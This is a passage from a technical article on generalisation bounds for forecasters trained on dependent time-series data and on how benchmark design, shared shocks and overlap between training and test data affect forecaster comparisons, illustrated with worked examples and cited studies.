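4. Do the same for the even-numbered blocks. The overall average is the mean of the two sets' averages, so it can be off by more than the margin only if at least one of them is. This doubles the probability of failure.

For the machine that switches between running and stopped with probability 0.1 a day, beta(n) = 0.8^n/2. A forecaster that always predicts "stopped" has a loss of 1 whenever the machine is running. With 10,000 days and blocks of 40, there are 125 odd-numbered blocks. Treating them as independent adds at most 125 × 0.8^40/2, or about 0.008, to the probability that the bound fails. Hoeffding's margin is 0.12 for 125 independent block averages, compared with 0.014 for 10,000 independent losses. Using both the odd- and even-numbered blocks, while keeping the total probability of failure at 5 per cent, raises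 the margin from 0.12 to 0.14.

The block length involves a trade-off:

| Block length | Blocks in each set | Cost of treating both sets as independent | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 250 | 2.9 | none (the cost exceeds 1) |
| 40 | 125 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | below 0.000001 | 0.21 |

If the forecaster uses the last d values, losses in an odd block also depend on some of the data between it and the previous odd block, so beta(a - d) replaces beta(a).

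### Why the margin is so wide

A series of 10,000 days has an effective sample size of about 1,111 for estimating this chain's mean. The normal approximation then gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.03 for the forecaster's expected loss, less than a quarter of the blocking margin.

Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each block average lies between 0 and 1. It therefore allows for all 40 days in a block being identical. The variance of a block average could then be as large as 0.25, but for this chain it is 0.05.

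Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, explain that Bernstein's inequality avoids much of this loss because its leading term contains the variance of the block sums. If the data were independent and the record long, blocking would barely widen the margin from Bernstein's inequality, but it would still multiply the squared margin from Hoeffding's by the block length. For the machine, Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of 0.07, again using both sets of blocks. To use it, however, an evaluator must know the variance of the block averages or find an upper limit for it.

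### From one forecaster to a class

Suppose an evaluator picks the best of 1,000 forecasters. The probability that at least one of them has a misleading average is at most the sum of the 1,000 separate probabilities. Accounting for all 1,000 forecasters raises the margin in the blocking example from 0.14 to 0.22. The mixing term is not multiplied by 1,000, because it applies once, to the event that at least one average is misleading.

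A class with continuous parameters contains infinitely many forecasters, so researchers have used several measures of flexibility in place of a simple count. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) reviews this history. Yu's bounds for yes-or-no predictions used the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of data points that a class can label in every possible way. In 2000, Ron Meir extended the approach to numerical forecasts with covering numbers. A covering number is the fewest forecasters needed for every member of the class to be close to at least one of them. Mohri and Rostamizadeh then used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random plus and minus signs. It can often be computed from the data, and the resulting bounds are usually tighter.

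In their stability paper, Mohri and Rostamizadeh measure the stability of the training algorithm instead of the complexity of the class of forecasters. An algorithm is stable if changing one training observation changes the loss at any point by at most a small amount s. This definition covers methods such as support vector regression, which penalise complicated solutions. The proof discards the observations around a training point to make that point nearly independent of the rest, and stability limits how much discarding them changes the fitted forecaster.

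*Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* extends blocking to standard economic models, whose losses have no upper limit and whose forecasts may depend on the entire past. The bound needs a limit on the typical size of the squared loss, but the model does not have to be correct. For an autoregression with d lags, the number of effectively different forecasters on n observations is at most

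(2en/(d + 1))^(d+1).

With two lags and 10,000 observations, this is about six trillion, but the penalty depends on its logarithm, which is only 29. For a model with unlimited memory, the proof cuts the memory to the last d values and adds a term for the resulting change in loss. A larger d reduces that term but leaves fewer usable blocks.

### Average risk and risk given the past

The expected loss in these bounds can be either the average risk, which is the expected loss on a new stretch of the series independent of the observed data, or the conditional risk, which is the expected loss on the next date given everything observed so far.

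The forecaster that always predicts "stopped" has an average risk of 0.5. Its conditional risk for tomorrow is 0.9 if the machine is running today and 0.1 if it is stopped. A longer record brings the past average loss closer to 0.5, but tomorrow's expected loss still differs from 0.5 by 0.4.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh call conditional risk the most realistic target for forecasting, and note that Yu, Meir and others had bounded only the average kind. They also show that the two are close after averaging over all possible training records. For losses between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

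b × s + beta(b)

for any number b of final training points that the proof removes. With s = 0.0002 and the machine's mixing rate, b = 28 gives 0.007. That average hides the gap for any particular record, because 0.9 and 0.1 cancel out to 0.5.

Average risk is still the right target for someone who will use a fixed forecaster for a long time. If the machine is running today, the expected average loss over the next 100 days is 0.52. A useful compromise is to bound the average loss over a coming period, given the past. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) bounds average risk but calls this conditional alternative more attractive for time series.

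### Bounds without mixing

*Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* is an attempt to bound forecast error by assuming stationarity but not mixing. Its main theorem concerns how far a forecaster's average risk exceeds its average past loss. The theorem states that, for a stationary series, the expected value of the largest such excess in a class of forecasters is at most the Rademacher complexity of the class.

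This cannot be true in general, as the machine that switches with probability 0.001 a day shows. Suppose the class contains two forecasters, "always running" and "always stopped", each with an average risk of 0.5. In the 91 per cent of 100-day records without a switch, one of them makes no errors. The expected largest gap between average risk and the error rate on the record is therefore at least 0.45, but the Rademacher complexity of the class is 0.08. A bound on average risk therefore requires some limit on dependence.

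Kuznetsov and Mohri bound conditional risk without assuming stationarity or mixing. They use the difference between each loss and its expected value given the past. This difference has mean zero given the past, however strong the dependence is, so the differences average out almost as independent ones would. The effects of dependence and change appear in a separate term of the bound, the discrepancy.

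Let q_1, ..., q_T be weights on the past losses that add up to 1. The discrepancy is

disc = sup {E[loss at T+1 given the past] - Σ q_t E[loss at t given its past]},

where the supremum is over all forecasters in the class. It is the largest amount by which any forecaster's next expected loss exceeds the weighted average of its earlier expected losses. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 - δ, every forecaster in the class satisfies

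E[loss at T+1 given the past] ≤ Σ q_t (loss at t) + disc + 2r + M‖q‖√(2 log(N/δ)).

N is the average number of forecasters needed to approximate the whole class to within r along the paths the series might take. ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It equals 1/√T when the weights are equal.

For one fixed forecaster and 10,000 equally weighted losses, the last term is only 0.024, even if the losses are strongly dependent, so the bound's usefulness depends on the discrepancy. If the machine is running today, the forecast "always stopped" has a discrepancy of about 0.4, and the bound correctly allows for an expected loss of 0.9 tomorrow. The forecast "tomorrow will be like today" has an expected loss of 0.1 at every date, so its discrepancy is zero even though the series is dependent.

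Weights can also remove the discrepancy. Kuznetsov and Mohri give a Markov chain example in which only dates that followed today's state receive any weight. For the machine, this means using roughly the 5,000 days that came after a running day. "Always stopped" then has a weighted average loss of about 0.9, no discrepancy, and a last term of 0.035. (The bound above is for weights fixed in advance, so choosing them from the data adds a further term.)

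The discrepancy can be nonzero even when the series is stationary. The tutorial slides by Mohri and Kuznetsov, *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*, list weakly stationary series with linear forecasters and squared loss as a case of zero discrepancy, which is correct for average risk but not for the conditional version the slides define. In the Gaussian autoregression with φ = 0.8 and unit-variance noise, always predicting zero has a long-run mean squared error of 2.8, but if today's value is 4, the expected squared error tomorrow is 11.2.

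### Can the discrepancy be estimated?

The discrepancy depends on a loss that has not happened yet, so Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two parts in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*. The first part compares the last s dates with the weighted record, and the evaluator can estimate it from the data. The second, Δ_s, compares the next date with the last s dates, and the evaluator has to assume that it is small.

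Estimating the first part increases the penalty. With 10,000 equal weights and one fixed forecaster whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the total statistical penalty rises from 0.024 to 0.30 when s = 100 and to 0.11 when s = 1,000. A larger s improves the estimate but requires assuming that the next date resembles a longer stretch of the past.

Kuznetsov and Mohri describe the assumption as mild. The table checks it for s = 100.

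| Situation | Δ_s for s = 100 |
|---|---|
| Two-state machine, "tomorrow will be like today" | 0 |
| Two-state machine running today, "always stopped" | about 0.38 on average |
| Independent data, distribution changing by at most 0.0001 per step | at most 0.005 |
| Structural break just after the record ends | up to 1 |

The assumption is reasonable for slow drift. It fails in the second row even though the series is stationary and mixes quickly, because the expected loss given the past changes from day to day. In the last row, no amount of past data can reveal the problem. An evaluator can check how well the assumption held at earlier dates, but this is evidence about the next forecast only if breaks are no more likely now than before.

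Slow drift also limits how accurate any method can be. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound by Barve and Long for yes-or-no predictions from independent but drifting data. The error grows at least as fast as the cube root of the product of the VC dimension and the change per step. For a VC dimension of 1 and a change of 0.0001 per step, this is about 0.05, ignoring constant factors, and a longer record does not reduce it.

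Mohri and Kuznetsov also use the theory to train forecasters, choosing the forecaster and the weights on training dates together. They minimise the weighted training loss plus penalties for using dates whose losses differ from recent ones, for moving far from equal weights, and for complicated forecasters. The method is similar to discarding old data after a break, but it can also give weight to an old period that resembles the present.

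In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler (2026) argue that discrepancy can greatly overstate the harm done by drift, and instead measure how far the best forecaster in the class has moved. Suppose an outcome equals a slope times an input with variance 1, plus noise, and the slope changes by 0.1. The old best forecaster has an extra squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. But the squared error of a forecaster whose slope was already wrong by 1 can rise by 0.21, and discrepancy takes the largest rise over the class. An increase in noise alone raises every forecaster's loss, and therefore the discrepancy, without changing which forecaster is best.

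This measure is useful for choosing or training a forecaster, but estimating how large next year's errors will be also requires accounting for the noise.

### Reducing the penalty for dependence

Blocking replaces n observations with far fewer blocks. Several results show that this reduction overstates the effect of dependence on learning, particularly under squared loss.

In *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) study least squares when the true prediction rule belongs to the class being fitted and the noise has mean zero given the past. They bound the excess risk, the extra squared error from estimating the rule. After an initial period whose length depends on the mixing rate, the excess risk falls at the same rate as for independent data.

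In a stationary first-order autoregression with coefficient φ and noise variance σ², estimating φ from n observations adds about σ²/n to the expected squared forecast error, whatever the value of φ. This excess risk is the product of the variance of the estimated coefficient, about (1 - φ²)/n, and the variance of the input it multiplies, σ²/(1 - φ²). Stronger dependence makes the inputs vary more, which magnifies any error in the coefficient but also makes the coefficient easier to estimate.

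The result depends on using the right model class. If a forecaster fits only a constant to the same series, the excess risk is the variance of the sample mean, which is nine times its value for independent data with the same variance. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound by Nagaraj and colleagues showing that, for linear regression with a wrong model, some loss of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

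Ziemann and colleagues later dropped the requirement that the class contain the true rule, provided that the class is convex and meets a condition on how extreme its predictions can be. The main term then depends on a variance that includes the correlations over time, and the block length affects only smaller terms. For the fitted constant, that variance is the long-run variance, so the theory gives the correct factor of nine instead of the factor of 40 or more that comes from the block length.

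*Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) weakens the mixing assumption. The proof uses a hypothetical game in which a player repeatedly chooses among forecasters and learns each outcome only d steps later. Because of the delay, each new loss is almost independent of what the player knows. The gap between future and past loss is at most the sum of three terms: the player's average regret (how much worse the player does than the trained forecaster), the dependence left after d steps, and √(2d log(1/δ)/n). The game never has to be played, because a known strategy with low regret is enough for the proof.

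The assumption concerns only the expected loss, and only in one direction, whereas beta-mixing covers every event. For "always stopped" on the original machine, a delay of 16 days gives a one-sided margin of 0.11, not much better than blocking. If the machine's state contributes only 1 per cent of the loss and the rest is independent from day to day, a delay of one day is enough, and the margin falls to 0.03. The blocking bound does not improve, because beta(n) is the same in both cases. When the whole loss depends on the past, the bound of Abélès and colleagues behaves as if there were n/d observations.

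Other recent papers extend the theory to neural networks or to series that switch between regimes, but dependence still widens their bounds:

- Do, Nguyen and Ho (2023), in *A Generalization Bound of Deep Neural Networks for Dependent Data*, let the distribution change as long as it approaches a final one. The bound adds the average distance from that final distribution. If the two-state machine always starts in the running state, this adds only 0.0002 over 10,000 days. The proof uses every observation instead of blocks, and the margin grows with the sum of the phi-mixing coefficients. However, requiring phi-mixing rules out Gaussian autoregressions.
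- *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) covers convolutional networks trained on one series. It keeps one example from each block, and describes the result as a conservative baseline.
- *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) covers very large networks trained by gradient descent. Its blocks have length (log n)², so 10,000 observations count as about 118 and a million as about 5,200.
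- *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies series that switch between regimes like the two-state machine. It keeps every constant explicit, so that an evaluator who knows the switching probabilities can calculate the bound.

### Are the bounds tight enough to use?

The table below shows the margin each method gives for "always stopped" on the two-state machine from 10,000 days of data. The phi-mixing row uses an inequality that Do and colleagues take from the 2010 journal version of Mohri and Rostamizadeh's stability paper.

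| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation with the long-run variance | 0.03 |
| Inequality for phi-mixing series | 0.07 |
| Blocking with Bernstein's inequality | 0.07 |
| Delayed online-to-PAC conversion (one-sided) | 0.11 |
| Blocking with Hoeffding's inequality | 0.14 |

A margin of 0.07 could be useful in some applications. But this case is favourable because the record is long, the mixing is fast and known, and a single forecaster is fixed in advance.

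The results on real data are much worse. *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* uses almost 12,000 days of data to calculate bounds for three forecasters of the log of IBM's squared daily returns, with absolute error as the loss.

| Forecaster | Training error | 95% upper bound on future error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility model | 1.44 | 15.92 |
| Autoregression with two lags | 1.49 | 15.00 |
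| Historical mean | 1.51 | 12.63 |

The bounds are eight to eleven times the training errors. The paper's formula implies that reducing the autoregression's penalty to half the model's training error would take about 14 million trading days of data, or more than 50,000 years.

Even these bounds are probably too optimistic, because they use blocks of only 9 or 11 days and rely on the doubtful estimate of zero dependence beyond eight days. Blocks long enough for the correlation of volatility to fall to 1 per cent would last about 1,150 days, leaving five blocks in each set.

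The paper recommends choosing the model with the lowest bound, here the historical mean, and suggests that the volatility model's 5 per cent improvement may be overfitting. That may be right, but the bounds are weak evidence for it, because the penalties are so much larger than the differences in training error that the ranking mostly reflects the number of parameters. A comparison on later data would test the improvement directly.

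For a standard macroeconomic model fitted to 245 quarters, the training error is 0.046 and the bound on future forecast error is 2.29. The bound is about 50 times the training error, although the paper describes the difference as three orders of magnitude. The paper estimates that the record contains at most about 25 nearly independent blocks, too few to conclude anything useful about a model with 11 parameters.

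*Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* attributes the looseness partly to such bounds having to hold for a very wide range of processes, and offers a less conservative alternative. The method draws random blocks of the record to build an artificial training series and an artificial test series, refits the model on the first, and records how much larger the error is on the second. After many repetitions, it adds the 95th percentile of these differences to the original training error. In simulations with autoregressions, the coverage quickly approached its target, even when the model was badly wrong. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a long record and still requires stationarity and sufficiently fast mixing.

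No general bound is yet tight enough to replace a test on held-out data in ordinary forecasting. If the forecaster is fixed before a separate test period, the error margin needs no penalty for choosing among many models, and a standard error based on the long-run variance gives a much narrower margin than the bounds do. Both the standard error and the bounds require stationary losses and fading dependence. The bounds are more useful before data collection, for calculating how many observations a given mixing rate and model size would require.

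## Evaluating forecasters on collections of many series

Most series are too short to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones. Ten years of monthly sales give at most 120 one-step errors, and serial dependence can make the effective sample size even smaller. Benchmarks therefore average each forecaster's score over thousands of short series.

Pooling relaxes the requirement that any single series remain stationary for a long time. However, it assumes that the series in the benchmark resemble those the forecaster will be used on, and that the forecast errors do not all depend on the same shocks.

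A collection of many series can show how forecasters handle events that are rare in any one series. Suppose the level of each series shifts about once in 50 years. A ten-year record of one series will probably contain no shift, so an evaluator can't learn from it how fast a forecaster recovers. A thousand such records contain about 200 shifts. If the shifts happen at different dates, the evaluator can estimate the recovery speed well. If all thousand series shift in March 2020, the evaluator can only measure recovery from a single event.

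A benchmark resembles the series a forecaster will be used on if the two are exchangeable, meaning that the next series could equally well have been any of those in the benchmark. Suppose forecaster A beats forecaster B by 0.2 on average on seasonal series and loses by 0.3 on all others. On a benchmark with 80 per cent seasonal series, A leads by 0.10. For a firm with 30 per cent seasonal series, B leads by 0.15. Enlarging the benchmark in the same proportions will not reveal this.

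A large fixed collection makes it harder to pick favourable data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, cite a study by Roque and colleagues in which carefully choosing just four datasets could make 46 per cent of the models look like the best.

### Shared shocks

Suppose N series each supply one loss differential at the same date, with equal variance s² and the same correlation r between every pair. Their average has variance

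s²[1 + (N - 1)r]/N,

so the N series are worth N/[1 + (N - 1)r] independent ones. With r = 0.05, 1,000 series are worth 19.6. A million would be worth 20, because the number can never exceed 1/r.

A correlation of 0.05 between the series' loss differentials is easy to overlook, but it can greatly reduce the t-value. It arises if a shock common to all the series accounts for 5 per cent of the variance of each differential. With about 1,000 series, an average differential of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 for each, the t-value falls from 6.3 under independence to 0.9. Repeating the comparison on 25 independent dates would raise it to 4.4, so a benchmark needs many dates as well as many series.

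Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, write the differential of series i at date t as

d_(i,t) = μ_i + λ_i f_t + u_(i,t),

where μ_i is the mean for that series, f_t is a common shock, λ_i is the series' response to it, and u_(i,t) is the rest. (They allow several common shocks.) The remainders may be correlated between neighbours. If each series has correlation 0.5 with nine others and none with the rest, 1,000 series are worth 182 independent ones and 10,000 are worth 1,818. This weak dependence averages out as the collection grows, whereas a common shock does not, unless positive and negative responses happen to cancel.

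One of their tests, which follows an approach by Driscoll and Kraay, allows for both kinds of dependence. It averages the differentials across series at each date and estimates the long-run variance from those averages. Akgun and colleagues compared growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. They found strong evidence of common shocks in the differentials and found little difference in accuracy between the two institutions.

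The same averaging is an easy check for any benchmark. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared 25 methods on monthly sales to 1,887 customers of a marketplace for technical repairs and installations. With 66,068 pooled losses, almost every difference from the company's own method was significant. Averaging within each calendar month left 25 values, and all nineteen methods that had beaten the company's method still did so significantly. The standard error from these monthly averages applies to new dates for the same customers, but not to different customers.

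### Totals and individual series

The company's method repeats the value from the same month of last year, adjusted for recent momentum. Islam and Mohammed compared it with eighteen other methods, using the same forecast dates for total sales and for individual customers. It ranked second on total sales, where no method was significantly better, and seventeenth on individual customers. On M5, a public collection of retail sales, a similar method ranked first on the total and last on individual series.

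Adding up customers cancels most of their separate fluctuations. In a typical month the total moved by 7 per cent of its average level, while the median customer's series moved by 32 per cent. Both rankings are correct, but a finance department planning total revenue needs the first ranking and an account manager needs the second.

### Benchmarks dominated by strong cycles

Since about 2021, many papers on neural forecasters have used the same nine datasets, which include electricity use, road traffic and weather. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong, persistent cycles dominate these data. Simple methods can reproduce such cycles, so a complex model's good scores are weak evidence that it improves on simple methods, particularly when a paper compares it only with other neural networks.

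Their main evidence is a comparison on measurements from electricity transformers. The table gives part of that comparison, the mean squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Forecaster | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (2022) | 0.460 | 0.308 | 0.352 | 0.183 |
| TimeMixer++ (2025) | 0.361 | 0.276 | 0.310 | 0.170 |
| TimesFM, pre-trained, not fitted to these data | 0.421 | 0.326 | 0.357 | 0.205 |
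| Tiny Time Mixers, pre-trained, as re-run by others | 0.363 | 0.262 | 0.283 | 0.158 |
| Autoregression with automatic choice of lags | 0.357 | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.163 |

The autoregression beats the first three networks on all four datasets, but Tiny Time Mixers beat it on three, so the table does not rule out gains from newer models. Small gaps are unreliable because most of the figures come from earlier papers with different set-ups. When Saqur and colleagues re-ran one small network on ETTh2 at 720 steps, its error was 0.383, while the published figure was 0.307. The four datasets cover only two electrical transformers, each at two sampling rates, so they are far from independent tests.

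Saqur and colleagues also object that average scores favour generalists. Suppose one forecaster comes second on each of three types of series, while three specialists each come first on one type, third on another and fourth on the other. The generalist's average rank is 2 and each specialist's is 2.67, yet someone with only one type of series should use the specialist that comes first on it. The average is the right criterion for a firm that must use one method for all its series.

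They propose evaluating forecasters by type of series. A paper would state the task it addresses, use data of that type, and include naive and classical methods suited to it. They also want benchmarks to contain more series with structural breaks, changing volatility and drifting relationships.

### Relating accuracy to measured properties

*ARIES* (2025) applies a similar idea to artificial data. It generates 1,500 series of 8,192 values from Gaussian processes and measures seven properties of each input window, including trend, seasonality, memory and stationarity. It then compares more than 50 forecasters at predicting 336 values from the previous 336. The models' accuracy differed most on windows with strong trends or long memory. *ARIES* also uses the results in a system that recommends models for a real series with similar properties.

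The finding on stationarity needs care. The table gives mean squared errors on windows that *ARIES* labels stationary and non-stationary.

| Forecaster | "Stationary" | "Non-stationary" |
|---|---|---|
| SOFTS, a neural network | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| Autoregression | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Repeating earlier values | 2.00 | 1.06 |

The paper's results show that noise is hard to predict, but they don't support its conclusion that stationary series are unlearnable. White noise with variance 1 would give the same errors the paper reports, about 1 for the best methods and 2 for repetition. The labelling rule selects windows close to noise because it requires them to pass two unit-root-type tests and to have autocorrelations that die out. Many of the "non-stationary" windows probably come from strictly stationary processes, since a Gaussian process can move slowly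 or in cycles and still be strictly stationary.

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, do the same kind of analysis on real data. They tested twelve pre-trained models on their benchmark, TIME, which has 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. An augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which can miss a change in variance, labelled 16.6 per cent of the series non-stationary. Chronos-2 ranked first on the stationary series and TimesFM-2.5 ranked first on the non-stationary series, while Toto ranked sixth on the stationary series and third on the non-stationary series. Most models also improved more on a seasonal naive forecast for the non-stationary series, partly because the naive forecast adapts badly to them.

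How the data are prepared affects what the scores mean. Qiao and colleagues flag for removal series that resemble white noise. Removing them makes models easier to tell apart but overstates how predictable a user's series will be. Their test detects only linear dependence, so it may also flag series whose volatility is predictable.

Dividing a benchmark's series by seven yes-or-no properties gives 128 possible groups, many with few series. The more groups an evaluator compares, the more differences arise by chance. Akgun and colleagues offer a joint test that two forecasters are equally accurate in every group, which can detect advantages that cancel out in the overall average but requires groups fixed in advance. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) addresses unknown groups.

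### When the test data may be in the training data

Developers of pre-trained forecasters build their training collections from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 such models and found that only 6 per cent had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. Overlap is hard to spot because archives rename, rescale and resample the same data.

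Removing the test series from the training data isn't enough if other series from the same dates remain, because a model trained on them has already learned about the common shock f_t. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz withheld Madrid metro ridership from training. Including bus, road and train data from the test period in the training set cut the error on the metro by 43 per cent.

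They also trained a small network to forecast the S&P 500 share index in 2020 without showing it that index. The first version's training data covered seven other share indices up to December 2019, and the second version's covered the same seven up to December 2020. Until 1 May, the second version's average error was about 190 points, compared with 217 for the first. After that, the two errors were almost equal. The second version did better in eight of ten runs, but these were ten random starts of one network on one crash, so they are weak evidence of the typical size of the effect.

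Overlap between training and test data does not always inflate scores much. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026, *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*) compared rain gauges in the training data of Chronos with nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. The gauges Chronos had trained on were slightly harder to forecast, both for Chronos and for five models whose listed training data included neither group. After adjusting for difficulty, the data were consistent with an advantage from overlap of at most about 5.2 per cent of the loss, or 5.7 per cent when allowing for storms shared by neighbouring gauges.

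Yang and colleagues then added exact copies of some series to further training. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast the copied series detectably better, and one showed no effect after 320. They estimate that Chronos was originally trained on each day of the rain records only about once. That explains the small effect here, but the result covers one variable and one family of models. They cite other work in which retraining the model Moirai without a benchmark's training data worsened its scores on most of the affected datasets.

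A suspiciously low error does not prove that the training and test data overlap. *TSFMAudit* (2026) points out that smooth trends and strong seasonality make some series easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them.

### How current benchmarks guard against overlap

GIFT-Eval supplies a training collection of about 230 billion values, separate from its 177 million test values. TIME and TempusBench use sources that earlier collections rarely or never included. Meyer and colleagues consider such measures insufficient and want every test observation to be later than all the training data of every model compared.

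Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) evaluate forecasters on data from 2026 in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. Live benchmarks go further by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) describes one of them, Impermanent, which scores forecasts of activity on the software platform GitHub as new data arrive. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) presents another continually updated benchmark.

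| Safeguard | Could the model have trained on the test series? | On other series from the same dates? | On older data of the same kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training collection (GIFT-Eval) | Only if developers add other data | Yes | Yes |
| Little-used sources (TIME, TempusBench) | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Test data later than every model | No | No | Yes |
| Forecasts made before the outcomes (Impermanent) | No | No | Yes |

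Live forecasting also prevents an evaluator from adjusting the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared thirteen forecasters on seven groups of series. Pre-trained models ranked first on five groups, with errors up to 28 per cent below those of the best classical method. On electricity, the classical Theta method ranked first, though several pre-trained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from a seasonal naive forecast. Neither seasonal strength nor a measure of irregularity explained this pattern, although seven groups are too few to rule out either.

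The largest gains were on page views of Wikipedia articles, which make up most of TimesFM's training data. The two versions of TimesFM ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a p-value below 0.00001 for this contrast. That overstates the evidence, because each group has a single forecast date and the same later events affect all its series. Training on Wikipedia page views is still a plausible explanation. Such training is a real advantage for forecasting page views, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to how well the models would forecast something else, such as hospital admissions.

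Later test data can't show how much overlap inflated an older score, because the series may have changed too. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one Chronos model's loss was about 8 per cent lower on rainfall recorded after its release than on records from 2010 to 2014 from the same pool of gauges, none of which were in its training data. Comparing models on the same new data does provide evidence that recent progress is real. On TIME, Qiao and colleagues found that the newer versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos consistently beat their predecessors, which would be unlikely if developers had only been fitting the old benchmarks more closely.
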